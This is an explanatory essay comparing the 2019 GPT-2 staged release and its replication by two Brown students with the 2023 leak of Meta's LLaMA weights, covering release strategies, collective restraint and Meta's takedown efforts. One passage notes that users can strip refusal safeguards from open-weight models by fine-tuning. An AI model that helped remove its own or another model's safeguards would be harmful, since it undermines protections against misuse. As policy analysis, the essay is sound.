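# The GPT-2 replication (2019) and the LLaMA weights leak (2023) as cases of broken collective restraint

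## What model weights are and how a developer can hold them back

In February 2019 OpenAI, the American company that later built ChatGPT, announced GPT-2, an AI model that writes text, but kept the largest version private. Six months later two graduate students at Brown University put a model of about the same ability online. In February 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced the LLaMA family of models and gave them only to applicants it had approved. Within a week someone had posted the files publicly. Both cases involve the weights of a language model, and both outcomes depended on how many people had to hold back for those weights to stay private.

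### Language models and their weights

A language model is a computer program that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. It writes a paragraph by predicting one word, adding that word to the text, and predicting again from the longer text. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word, using 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Web pages contain questions followed by answers and articles followed by summaries, so a program that predicts them well acquires some ability to answer questions and summarise.

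A language model is a program that performs a very long series of multiplications and additions. The stored numbers it uses in these calculations are its parameters, commonly called its "weights". They start out random. During training, a program compares the model's guess at the next word in a text with the actual next word, slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have improved the guess, and repeats this a very large number of times. The developer then saves the parameters in a file. The largest version of GPT-2 has 1.5 billion of them. The LLaMA models have between 7 and 65 billion, according to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023). At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the largest GPT-2 takes up about 3 gigabytes and the largest LLaMA about 130, so either fits on an ordinary external drive.

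Anyone who has the file and a fairly short program to carry out the arithmetic can run the model without an account, a payment or the developer's knowledge. The main limit is hardware, because the largest models need more memory than a home computer has. However, developers have worked to improve smaller models. *LLaMA*, Meta's paper on its models of that name, reports that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3, OpenAI's far larger successor to GPT-2, on most tests and could run on a single graphics processor, the type of chip that does most AI computing.

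Publishing model weights is permanent because every copy is as complete as the original. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that released weights "cannot be recalled", which applies to frontier developers in 2026 as it did to OpenAI in 2019. A company can ask a website to delete the file, as Meta did after the leak, but this does not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

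Anyone who has the weights can also continue training them. Fine-tuning means training a little longer on a small, chosen set of texts, which changes the parameters and therefore the output. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and could then generate reviews with a chosen star rating and product category, which also showed how someone might mass-produce fake ones. Fine-tuning costs little compared with the original training because the weights already contain the language patterns extracted from millions of pages.

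The same procedure can also remove behaviours from a model. Developers now commonly train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models (those whose weights anyone may download), warns that users can get round such safeguards by fine-tuning. This matters less for the two cases here than for later models, because GPT-2 and the first LLaMA were plain next-word predictors with few refusals to remove, so the worry in 2019 and 2023 was mostly about what people would train the models to do.

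### Two ways out: replication and leak

AI researchers can publish a paper, its training code, its dataset and the model's weights separately, and by custom they have published as many of these as possible. The paper describes the method and reports test scores. The training code is the program that carries out the method, the dataset is the text it processes, and the weights are the result. A person who has the weights can generate text without reading the paper, but studying the GPT-2 paper doesn't give a reader a working model.

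In February 2019, OpenAI published the GPT-2 paper, a much smaller version of the model, and the code for generating text from it, but withheld the dataset, the training code and the large model's weights. In 2023, Meta published a paper on its LLaMA models and the code for running them. It released neither the training code nor the assembled dataset, and it sent the weights only to approved applicants.

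How much does withholding the weights achieve if outsiders can put together the rest for themselves? Shevlane, in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral dissertation based on 42 interviews with people in AI research, offers a deliberately crude formula: a trained model results from code, data and compute, meaning computing power. Somebody who can assemble all three can make the model again. For GPT-2 none of them was far out of reach:

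- **Code.** OpenAI had published the structure of the model along with the smaller version. A German undergraduate who attempted his own copy told Shevlane that this was "basically 80% of what you need".
- **Data.** OpenAI kept its dataset but described how it had built it, by collecting the web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three points of approval. The Brown students followed the description and published their version as OpenWebText, which people were still downloading close to 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).
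- **Compute.** Shevlane puts the bill at 25,000 to 50,000 dollars. The students' own estimate, in the post by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, is about 50,000.

In a note that Willison (2026) reproduces, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy estimates that OpenAI's training run cost about 43,000 dollars at 2019 prices, and reports that he can now train a model that scores better on a set of 22 tests in about three hours for 73 dollars. The cost has therefore fallen roughly 600-fold in seven years, through better methods as well as better chips, so high training costs protect a developer's model less every year.

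Replication is making a new model of about the same ability from published information. The person who does it has never seen the original weights and produces different ones that perform similarly, perhaps a little worse. A leak is the unauthorised sharing of the original weights by someone who has them. Recipients get an exact copy in the time it takes to transfer the file, without needing the code, data and compute used to train the model.

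A developer has different defences against leaks and replication. It can guard against leaks by choosing recipients carefully, binding them with a licence, and storing the weights securely. These measures don't stop an outsider from training a similar model, because the outsider has broken no promise and taken nothing that belonged to the developer. The developer can only withhold its code and data, hope the cost deters the outsider, or persuade them not to do it. Each copy the developer hands out increases the number of people who could leak the model. The number who could replicate it grows as techniques spread and computing gets cheaper, whatever the developer does.

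Shevlane observes that as models grow, it becomes harder to reproduce the trained model from the paper and code. When models are small, other researchers can usually reproduce withheld weights on the machines they already have. When a model costs millions to train, withholding the weights excludes nearly everyone, at least for a time, and the weights are much easier to obtain through a leak than through replication.

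### The range of release options

Developers can choose a level of access between publishing everything and publishing nothing. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels, from fully closed, where outsiders may not even know the model exists, to fully open, where they can download every component, including the training data. Solaiman worked on OpenAI's reports about the GPT-2 release before joining Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models.

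*Full release* puts the weights online for anyone to download. Many developers who do this keep the training data private, so outsiders can run and alter the model but cannot see what went into it. Solaiman calls such models "downloadable" and reserves "fully open" for those released with all their components, such as GPT-J, from the volunteer research group EleutherAI.

*Staged release* means publishing smaller versions of a model first and larger ones later, and watching for misuse in between. OpenAI introduced the term for GPT-2, whose four sizes it published over nine months. It said this would give people time to study each model and judge its effects before the next one came out. The developer can stop the sequence if something goes wrong, but it cannot take back the versions it has already published.

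*Gated access* means giving the weights only to applicants the developer approves, as Meta did with LLaMA. Solaiman, writing in the same month as Meta's announcement, considered this unreliable as a technical barrier because researchers share things with each other and the developer cannot see them do it. She still thought it was useful as an obstacle, though how useful depends on who screens the applicants. Shevlane interviewed the lead author of another 2019 text generator, who sent its weights to researchers who emailed him. He vetted them by looking up their names on Google.

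With *hosted access*, the weights stay on the developer's computers. People use the model through a website, or connect their own software through an interface called an API, and receive only the output. The developer can log what they do, limit how much they use the model, and close their accounts, but it can do none of this to someone running a downloaded copy. Hosted access also restricts outside researchers, who can put questions to the model but cannot examine its internal workings.

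Developers can combine these options, since they concern different aspects of a release: when it happens, who gets access, and in what form. By May 2019 OpenAI was releasing GPT-2 to the public in stages while sharing the larger versions with selected partners in AI and security. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, planned to start with hosted access in 2022 and publish the weights afterwards, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version opened.

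Developers now vary widely in how long they hold back weights. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) compares five releases by the days between announcement and downloadable weights. OpenAI took 264 days to publish the largest GPT-2. Meta's Llama 3.1, the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss came with weights on the day they were announced. Moonshot, another Chinese company, opened hosted access to its Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. The five models were hand-picked, so they don't establish a trend, and the list leaves out models whose developers never published the weights. But they show that a developer who intends to publish weights no longer needs to take months to do so.

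### Collective restraint

OpenAI could not keep models like GPT-2 off the internet on its own. Every other group able to train one had to hold back too, and for a while several did. Shevlane reports that Hugging Face and the Israeli company AI21 built similar models in 2019 and said they would follow OpenAI's release timing, although AI21 thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger.

Collective restraint exists when several parties could each release something and all refrain. Any one of them can end it for all. Suppose ten hikers know of a hot spring that is on no map, and each keeps quiet about it to prevent crowds. They may never have met or agreed to do this. If one of them posts directions, the other nine cannot restore the secret by staying silent.

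In 2019 restraint depended on everyone who could put together the code, data and compute to replicate GPT-2, and nobody had a list of those people. In 2023 it depended mainly on the people to whom Meta had sent the LLaMA weights. Meta knew who they were and had licensed the weights to them for non-commercial research, so the person who leaked the weights violated the licence. The Brown students who replicated GPT-2, by contrast, had made no commitment to OpenAI. The two acts look quite different ethically, but either was enough to end the restraint for everyone.

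The table counts the days from each announcement to the day the public could first download the original weights or a model of about equal ability.

| | GPT-2 | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | Meta |
| Model size | 1.5 billion parameters (largest version) | 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters |
| Announced | 14 February 2019 | 24 February 2023 |
| Stated reason for restraint | Concern that people would use it to generate deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale | "To maintain integrity and prevent misuse" |
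| How the restraint ended | Replication: two Brown University students published the weights of their own equivalent on 22 August 2019 | Leak: someone shared the original weights publicly on 3 March 2023 |
| Days elapsed | 189 | 7 |

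## GPT-2 in 2019: who held back, who released, and how the delay ended

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes. On 14 February 2019 it published the smallest, which has 124 million parameters, and kept the other three.

OpenAI feared that people would use the largest version to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and send spam and phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or money. People could already do all this by hand, but OpenAI worried that the model would make it cheap. It did not claim that GPT-2 wrote reliably. A good sample usually took a few tries, about half the samples were reasonable on subjects that are common on the web, such as Brexit, and the model sometimes described fires burning under water.

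OpenAI also expected other researchers to reproduce the model. It thought that withholding the weights would limit how many groups could do so at first and give the field time to discuss its publication norms (shared expectations about what to publish, when and to whom). It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. In the February announcement, OpenAI did not promise to publish the larger versions, only to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months. It adopted the term "staged release" only in May, when it published the 355-million-parameter version, and MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of OpenAI's stance.

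Most academic language researchers reacted badly to the announcement. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), posted the next day on the website of fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, lists their two complaints, that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to make it sound special. The writer agreed that GPT-2 involved no leap in method but thought these critics had missed the point. Other researchers resented that journalists had tried the model before they had.

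Shevlane, whose interviews are the main source for most of what follows, thinks OpenAI could hardly have avoided being accused of hype. AI researchers earn credit for creating powerful new capabilities, so a lab that warns people about a capability it created is also claiming credit for it. Many university researchers already thought that company labs took more than their share.

### The other groups that could build one

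Shevlane gives several reasons why it was hard to coordinate the other groups able to train a comparable model. AI researchers work in many organisations, and nearly 500 of them contributed papers to one large conference in 2020. Universities have little power to stop their staff publishing, and researchers build careers on publishing, especially on fashionable subjects such as language models. Most of the techniques had already been published. An assistant professor at New York University told the press that one person with enough computing power could reproduce GPT-2 in a month or two.

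At least eight groups trained something comparable, or tried to, before OpenAI published its largest version.

| Group | Model | What the group published | Weights it kept back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own GPT-2, by May 2019 | A chatbot demonstration | Any model bigger than OpenAI's latest release |
| University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | Grover, late May 2019 | Training code, smaller versions, detectors of machine-written text | The larger versions; the largest until September 2019 |
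| Connor Leahy, undergraduate in Munich | Attempted copy of the largest GPT-2, June 2019 | Code and smaller versions | The 1.5-billion version |
| Researchers at Facebook and Harvard | 1.4 billion parameters, June 2019 | A paper on detecting machine-written text | All |
| AI21 | HAIM, by August 2019 | A 345-million version | Any larger version |
| NVIDIA | Megatron, 8.3 billion parameters, August 2019 | Training code | All |
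| Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, students at Brown | OpenGPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters, 22 August 2019 | Weights and dataset | None |
| Salesforce | CTRL, 1.6 billion parameters, September 2019 | Weights | None |

Few of those who held back seem to have shared OpenAI's fears. A Hugging Face employee told Shevlane that the company had borrowed so much from GPT-2 that publishing a large version first would have been unfair. The company also assumed OpenAI would publish soon. AI21 wrote that it was following OpenAI's lead "for now" out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the problem, although it doubted that anyone could suppress text generation.

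The Grover team came closest to building the kind of model OpenAI was worried about. They trained Grover on news articles with their headlines and web addresses, so that a user could supply a headline and address and get a matching article. In the team's tests, people rated Grover's propaganda as more trustworthy than human-written propaganda in the same style. The team wanted to study the threat, and found that it could adapt the same models to detect machine-written news.

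Rowan Zellers, Grover's lead author, thought OpenAI was wrong to keep GPT-2 from researchers, because they could not prepare defences against a model they couldn't study. He told Shevlane that he was not worried about his own largest model either. He kept it off the internet because publishing it straight away might "rub people the wrong way", and emailed it to researchers who asked. He checked these researchers so lightly that a determined impostor could probably have got a copy. His team also published its training code, which OpenAI had not done.

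NVIDIA's Megatron was more than five times the size of the largest GPT-2, and an OpenAI employee told Shevlane that NVIDIA withheld the weights to avoid bad press. NVIDIA gave up little by withholding them. It sells the chips on which most developers train their models, so it had a reason to publish the code, which helped customers train very large models on those chips. Giving away a finished model would have done much less for sales. Shevlane reports no motive for the researchers at Facebook and Harvard.

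Companies found it easier to hold back than universities did. They review papers before publication and can block them, and they employ lawyers, policy teams and press officers to consider the risks of publishing. One doctoral student in Europe told Shevlane that a lab paying someone $200,000 a year can tell them to follow a norm.

The caution also continued into 2020. That January, Google described a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters but withheld the weights while it assessed the risks, and soon afterwards Microsoft announced a 17-billion-parameter model without releasing it. The evidence about motives is thinner for these models. Google cited safety and bias, but Shevlane could not interview the people behind them, and his account of Microsoft's thinking comes from an OpenAI employee, who had some interest in believing that OpenAI's example had worked.

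OpenAI's own report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), describes several of these groups as labs with a similarly cautious mindset. That description fits what the groups did. But if they were waiting mostly out of courtesy or concern for their reputation, they had little reason to keep waiting once someone else had published.

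### Connor Leahy changes his mind

Connor Leahy, a computer science student at the Technical University of Munich, had taught himself machine learning in his spare time. On 6 June, Leahy (2019) announced in two blog posts that he had replicated the largest GPT-2 and would put it online on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, the technical post, he estimates that he spent around 200 hours on the project, mostly in April and May, and 600 to 800 euros of his own money on preparing the data and testing the code. He had never used a transformer, GPT-2's type of model, before. The training run lasted about a week and cost him nothing, because Google lent him the machines, whose computing power he valued at about 43,000 dollars.

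Leahy told Shevlane that he had admired OpenAI but came to assume it was hoarding its model out of corporate greed. The secrecy also made the project more attractive to him. He guessed that OpenAI's warnings would put off people with established careers in the field, but he was a student with nothing to lose, and for him it was "much cooler to do something scary".

He published his code and some smaller models with the announcement rather than waiting until July. One of these models was slightly larger than the biggest that OpenAI had released by then. Most of the people who wrote to him seemed to want the full model released too. Zellers shared the post as evidence against staged release, since even an undergraduate could apparently copy GPT-2.

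Leahy had also emailed OpenAI, and by the next day he was on a Skype call with Jack Clark, who led its policy team, and some of the GPT-2 researchers. Clark told him more about possible misuse than OpenAI had published, citing Russia's disinformation campaign during its annexation of Crimea as an example. Leahy liked the people he spoke to and came to take the possible harms more seriously, but he still planned to release the model.

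Leahy then spoke to Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that works on how to build superintelligent AI safely and whose work Leahy admired. Shlegeris did not think that releasing this model would do much direct harm, but he worried about later AI systems, which he expected to be far more dangerous. He argued that their developers would need time to make them safe, and would be less likely to take it if they felt they had to rush to publish. He saw the staged release of GPT-2 as an early attempt to build a norm under which a lab can take its time, and thought Leahy would be helping to break that norm before it had formed if he published.

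This persuaded him completely. He told Shevlane that the default among researchers was to publish everything and mock anyone who didn't, and that he had been part of the problem. He also feared becoming the "famous case" of the first person to defy the new norm. On 13 June, a week after the announcement, he wrote that he would not release the model.

Shlegeris's argument doesn't depend on GPT-2 being dangerous, so showing that GPT-2 did no harm doesn't refute it. That also makes its limits unclear. It seems to apply to any model whose developer asks for more time, even for weak reasons, so it would have researchers defer to mistaken caution as readily as to justified caution. The restraint it recommends also helps only if other people notice the precedent and follow it.

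Leahy's model turned out to be poor. In his *Addendum*, which he also posted on 13 June, he compares the two models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text. A lower score is better, and a perplexity of 100 means roughly that the model is as uncertain as someone choosing among 100 equally likely words. With OpenAI's help he arrived at these scores on three standard tests:

| Test | Largest GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
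|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| PTB | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy did not think his model was as dangerous at generating text as even the smallest GPT-2, which anybody could already download. He had let training data leak into his test data, which made the model look better than it was, and he had generated his published samples with a copy that was halfway through training. He blamed the model's weakness on quirks in his training setup, which he thought he could easily fix but then decided not to. Zellers told Shevlane that Leahy had got nearly everything right and that his main mistake was using too little data.

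The model Leahy withheld was therefore much less valuable than he or his readers had believed when he announced it. He insisted that its quality made no difference to his argument, and he thought a skilled person might still save computing time by starting from it. But he posted his decision and the bad scores on the same day, and it is easier to withhold a model when you know it doesn't work very well.

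### Gokaslan and Cohen release OpenGPT-2

On 20 August OpenAI published the 774-million-parameter version. In the accompanying post, OpenAI wrote that coordination was "difficult, but possible". It said it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but that nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model. Gokaslan and Cohen released their full-size replication two days later.

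The master's students who replicated GPT-2 had no experience of language modelling. In their post, Gokaslan and colleagues credit Grover for most of the method. The students took the Grover team's training code, changed it to match how GPT-2 was trained, and left most of the settings alone. Zellers and his colleagues had held back the weights of their largest model, but the code they released saved the students much of the work.

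After collecting the web pages behind popular Reddit links, the students removed videos and PDFs. They also removed Wikipedia, because researchers use its text to test language models and a model trained on that text would score too well. They then removed documents that weren't in English, and found and removed near-copies by checking how many short sequences two documents had in common. Finally, they removed very short documents because they had noticed that these tended to be badly written.

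OpenAI had said little about how it cleaned its data, so much of this was guesswork. By the time OpenAI published a sample of its dataset, the students had already built their own version. They saw from the sample that OpenAI had kept shorter documents than they had and had capped the length of long ones.

The guesses did little damage. The students reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most of the tests they ran. Shevlane reads their figures as generally slightly worse than the largest GPT-2 and better than the 774-million-parameter version that OpenAI had published that week. Leahy had worked from the same published description of GPT-2 and got scores several times worse. Students could replicate GPT-2, but doing so was less straightforward than either post implied, and having Grover's working code probably helped a good deal.

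The students' estimate of 50,000 dollars covers training the model once. Their whole project used about 500,000 dollars' worth of computing, all of it free. They trained ten models, changing the dataset or some other detail each time, and the first was the best. Their post originally gave the larger figure, but they removed it as misleading after a commenter asked whether "you can too" applied only to people with a spare 500,000 dollars. Gokaslan told Shevlane that someone willing to wait more than a month could train one such model for under 10,000 dollars.

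These figures apply to different situations. Someone who already knew the right settings could have spent only $10,000 or $50,000. Gokaslan and Cohen did not know in advance that their first attempt would be their best, and a stranger starting from scratch in early 2019 wouldn't have known either. After 22 August, nobody needed to spend anything on training because the finished weights were free.

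The students, Gokaslan and Cohen, wrote several times to the researchers who had made GPT-2 to ask for technical advice, but got no answer. They never told OpenAI's policy team that they intended to publish. Leahy had publicly announced his plan and a release date, and he was speaking to OpenAI within a day. Nobody at OpenAI had the same chance to argue with Gokaslan and Cohen, and it is unclear whether Shlegeris's argument would have persuaded them.

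In their post they argued that OpenAI's strategy only made sense if GPT-2 was hard to replicate. Since two beginners had managed it, many other people could too, and some of them might be malicious. Keeping the model private would then mainly hamper people trying to defend against it, because Grover had shown that language models are good at detecting machine-written text. They described the release as a first step towards countering future abuse. They had tested for themselves whether beginners could replicate GPT-2, but whether openness favours defenders is a separate question.

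### Why Google supplied the computing power

Leahy, the Brown students, the Grover team and Salesforce all trained their models on Google's cloud service. Leahy and the students got their computing through the TensorFlow Research Cloud, which gives researchers free use of TPUs, Google's AI chips.

Leahy had at first received machines with too little memory for a model of GPT-2's size, and had more or less given up. When the programme's staff wrote to ask for feedback, he mentioned what he had been trying to do and that he would need a full "pod", a large cluster of the chips. They offered him one. He told Shevlane that he was in a lecture when the email came and almost fell off his chair. He suspected that someone at Google found the whole thing funny and wanted to see what would happen.

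Gokaslan had a more commercial explanation. Developers have to write training code for very large models with a particular kind of chip in mind, and for a while in 2019 it was much easier to train a model of GPT-2's size on Google's chips than on NVIDIA's. Every paper about such a model advertised this, and companies that wanted to build on the work would find it simplest to rent the same chips from Google. He said GPT-2 was "really good marketing" for Google's chips. NVIDIA's publication of the Megatron code in August makes sense as a reply, since it gave NVIDIA's customers an easy way to train models of that size.

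This account comes from the people who received the computing power, and Shevlane quotes nobody from the Google programme. But it fits what the programme's staff did next. After Leahy's announcement attracted so much attention, they were still happy to help the Brown students but asked them to release their model quietly, because they did not want press stories about Google handing out dangerous computing power. The students thanked Google in their post and added that its support did not mean it endorsed their views.

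Google was therefore paying for other people's copies of GPT-2 a few months before it decided against releasing its own chatbot. A company that rents out computing power profits when customers train large models, whatever its researchers think about publishing them. Google might have delayed both student projects by refusing support, though it probably wouldn't have delayed the Brown students for long. Gokaslan told Shevlane that a friend at a start-up had spare Google credits they could have used.

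### How the delay ended

In September Salesforce, a business software company, published its language model CTRL. Critics of OpenAI had argued in February that GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be much use to a propagandist. Salesforce had designed CTRL to be steerable, so a user could ask for text in a particular style, such as that of a news story or posts on Reddit's forum for conspiracy theories. The licence let people do almost anything with the model. Salesforce asked them not to use it for purposes such as promoting violence or abusing human rights, but acknowledged in its paper that the request had no legal force.

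The researchers argued that publishing would let other scientists check their results and give defenders the tools they needed, and that researchers could not govern misuse by agreeing among themselves to hold back. They had discussed the release with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and researchers together and was working with OpenAI on publication norms. They did not contact OpenAI's policy team.

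The Grover team released its largest model the same month, reasoning that one more would do little harm now that several other large language models were public. The team had waited even though it did not believe in the danger. Restraint of this kind tends to end once others publish, because even people who do believe in the danger can see less point in waiting.

OpenAI published the 1.5-billion-parameter version on 5 November, 75 days after OpenGPT-2 appeared. It said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and that readers found this version barely more convincing than the one it had released in August. People in a survey gave the two versions credibility scores of 6.91 and 6.72 out of 10, respectively. OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, but said it had kept to its original plan in order to give the field an example of a full staged release.

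The replications influenced this decision, though probably not its timing. OpenAI had been taking them into account since May, when it justified releasing the 355-million version partly by saying that many groups could already train something similar. In their November report, Solaiman and colleagues accept that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy, because a motivated person could replicate the results whatever OpenAI did. An OpenAI employee whom Shevlane calls Cameron admitted that the spread of similar models had contributed to the final release. But on 20 August, before the Brown students released OpenGPT-2, OpenAI had said that it planned to release the largest version "in a few months", and it did. If the students had forced OpenAI to act, it would probably have released the model sooner.

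OpenAI also made these decisions knowing little about other groups' work. Solaiman and colleagues write that it was largely unable to find out how far other groups' replications had got, because researchers keep unfinished work private and OpenAI often did not know whom to approach inside another organisation. Before the February announcement, it had not known whether or how soon other labs would build and publish similar models. Their report recommends that AI labs set up channels for sharing this kind of information.

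Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. He estimates that about four to seven months passed before a malicious person could have downloaded a model similar to the largest GPT-2. Several groups that could have published one earlier chose to wait, but others knowingly undermined the plan. The lower end of his range probably reflects the release of Grover, almost four months after the announcement, and the upper end roughly matches the release of CTRL.

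Gokaslan thought GPT-2 was a poor candidate for staged release because it was too easy to copy. Shevlane partly agrees, but he also attributes much of the delay to the model's size. GPT-2 was so large for 2019 that students needed to borrow machines from a company to copy it, and Google lent them the machines for its own reasons.

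## LLaMA in 2023: how the weights got out and what Meta did next

The largest LLaMA model was much harder to replicate than GPT-2. *LLaMA* reports a training time of about 21 days on 2,048 NVIDIA A100 chips, or roughly a million chip-hours. Renting an A100 cost about two dollars an hour in 2023, so one training run would have cost an outsider around two million dollars, some forty times the Brown students' estimate for GPT-2. But Meta was sending the finished weights to people who applied for them.

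### What Meta announced

On 24 February 2023 Meta published a paper on the four models, the code for running them, and a form for requesting the weights. It trained the two larger models on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and used only text that others could also obtain. About two-thirds came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The rest came from sources such as Wikipedia, scientific papers, books, and code from the website GitHub.

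The researchers' main claim was that small models could match much larger ones. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA is less than a tenth the size of GPT-3, but it scored higher on five of the seven common-sense reasoning tests for which the paper lists both models' scores, and slightly lower on the other two. The 65-billion version did about as well as the best models from Google and its sister company DeepMind on many tests, though it trailed them by a few points on MMLU, a broad exam in school and professional subjects. People could already download several large models, such as BLOOM and GPT-NeoX, but the researchers thought none came close to DeepMind's.

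Meta considered applications from academics, people in government and civil society organisations, and industrial research laboratories anywhere in the world. It decided case by case and allowed only noncommercial research.

Meta's official reason for these limits was to prevent misuse. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, more bluntly blamed the reaction to Galactica, a language model for scientific text that Meta had released in November 2022 with an online demonstration and open access to the model. Galactica cited papers that did not exist and produced an article on the benefits of eating crushed glass. Scientists objected loudly, and Meta shut the demonstration down after three days. Goldman (2024), in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*, reports that when someone asked LeCun on X why LLaMA was not open to everyone, he answered that people "threw vitriol at our face"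 the last time.

Both reasons may be true, but they call for different precautions. A company that fears misuse needs to keep the wrong people out, while one that fears another round of criticism gets much of what it wants from having an application form, even if the form doesn't work. Rowan Zellers had withheld the largest Grover model in 2019 for a similar reason.

Meta has not published how many applicants it approved. When it announced the next version in July, Meta (2023) reported more than 100,000 requests for access, many of which may have come in after the leak made the model famous. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, numerous Reddit users claimed that Meta had granted access without much questioning, but anonymous comments are weak evidence of how carefully Meta checked applicants.

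### How the weights spread

On Friday 3 March someone posted a torrent of the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People who download a file by torrent also pass pieces of it to each other, so Meta could not stop the sharing by getting one computer shut down. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* describes how quickly the link spread. Someone also mocked Meta by formally proposing that it add a torrent link to its own code page.

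Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared the leaked files with the copy Meta distributed and confirmed that they matched, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*.

The most detailed account of the next couple of days comes from Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who helped spread the files. He gave an interview to The Verge on 6 March and later posted the text under his username, shawwn. Presser had started downloading the torrent, which he expected to take more than 16 hours, when he found a working link to Meta's servers among the files that had already arrived. The leaker had apparently included it by accident. Presser used the link to download the models in about half an hour. He told his followers on Twitter, and Meta disabled the link within two hours.

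By then it was about two in the morning and Presser was partying with friends. He went down to the basement and, 90 minutes later, had put a copy on a storage service that did not charge for downloads. He knew from trying to share a version of GPT-2 for a chess project that sending such large files to so many people would normally cost thousands of dollars. His announcement got more than 140,000 views, and he assumed that thousands of people had downloaded the models. He had earlier assembled Books3, one of the collections of books on which Meta trained LLaMA.

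Presser did not think a Meta employee was responsible. Meta sent approved applicants a download link for the weights, and he believed the torrent contained the link sent to the leaker. He assumed that Meta had generated a separate link for each person and kept a list, so it could identify the leaker, and said he would be shocked if it hadn't.

He was guessing about how Meta's system worked, and Meta refused to discuss the origin of the leak with The Verge. Even a perfect match would only identify the applicant Meta had sent the link to, who might have shared it. But a link of this kind makes it much more likely that the files came from an approved copy than from a break-in at Meta or a member of its staff.

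In the first few days after the leak, people on Twitter posted terrible output from the models, and Presser began to suspect that Meta had exaggerated how good they were. Meta's code picked unlikely words too often and had no penalty for repetition, so the text repeated itself. After changing the settings, Presser thought the results were close to GPT-3's. He based this impression mostly on how much the model got right about Star Trek, but it suggests that a skilled outsider could get better results from the weights than Meta's own code did.

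Researchers disagreed about what the leak meant. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, pointed out that it made LLaMA the most capable language model available to the public, but that hardly anyone had documented malicious use of the slightly weaker models already available. Chris Meserole, who directed an AI programme at the Brookings Institution, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in "the worst place of all", because most people still could not use LLaMA while any malicious person who looked for it could.

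### Statements and takedown notices

Meta responded on Monday 6 March with a statement that neither confirmed nor denied the leak. It acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* printed the statement in full, including Meta's point that it had shared earlier language models in the same way. Nellis reported for Reuters that day, in *Meta will keep releasing AI tools despite leak claims*, that Meta had no plans to change its approach.

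Meanwhile, Meta was trying to get the copies removed. It asked Hugging Face to take down a page that used LLaMA. A Hugging Face staff member, osanseviero, posted a notice on that page titled *Legal issue(s)*, inviting Meta and the page's owner to make their cases publicly. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, warned users not to upload the weights.

On 20 March a contractor acting for Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about Presser's download script. In it, Meta (2023) claimed exclusive rights in LLaMA and asked GitHub to remove the material and take action against the account holder. GitHub applied the notice to Presser's project and all the copies other users had made of it, 403 repositories in total. It is doubtful that copyright covers model weights, since a program calculates them from other people's text. But websites that receive such a notice usually remove the material first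 and let the parties argue afterwards.

The notice reached GitHub 17 days after the torrent appeared. It made the files harder to find for people who relied on Presser's script and may have discouraged companies from using them, but it had no effect on the torrent. Meta had disabled the download link more quickly because it controlled the server.

Meta has not publicly identified the person who posted the torrent or announced any penalty, though it may have dealt with them privately. Presser kept his GitHub account after the complaint, and his interview was still posted there more than a year later.

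### What people built with LLaMA

The files were of little use to most people at first. Stella Biderman, director of EleutherAI, said in a Verge article on 8 March that the main constraint would be hardware. Two days later Georgi Gerganov, a Bulgarian programmer, released llama.cpp, a program that could run the smaller models on a laptop.

Llama.cpp made the models smaller by storing their parameters less precisely. Using 4 bits per parameter instead of 16 shrinks the 7-billion-parameter model from about 14 gigabytes to about 4 and makes its predictions only a little worse. Gerganov published the program without any weights, so users had to supply their own, whether they were university researchers with approved copies or people who had got the files from 4chan.

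On 13 March a group at Stanford University announced Alpaca. LLaMA could only continue a text, so a user who typed a question might get more questions back. The Stanford group fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on 52,000 examples of instructions with suitable answers, generated with one of OpenAI's models. The result followed instructions much as OpenAI's model did. They put the cost at under 600 dollars. Academics were among those Meta had invited to apply for LLaMA. The Stanford group published their data and training code, put a demonstration online, and asked Meta for guidance before releasing any weights.

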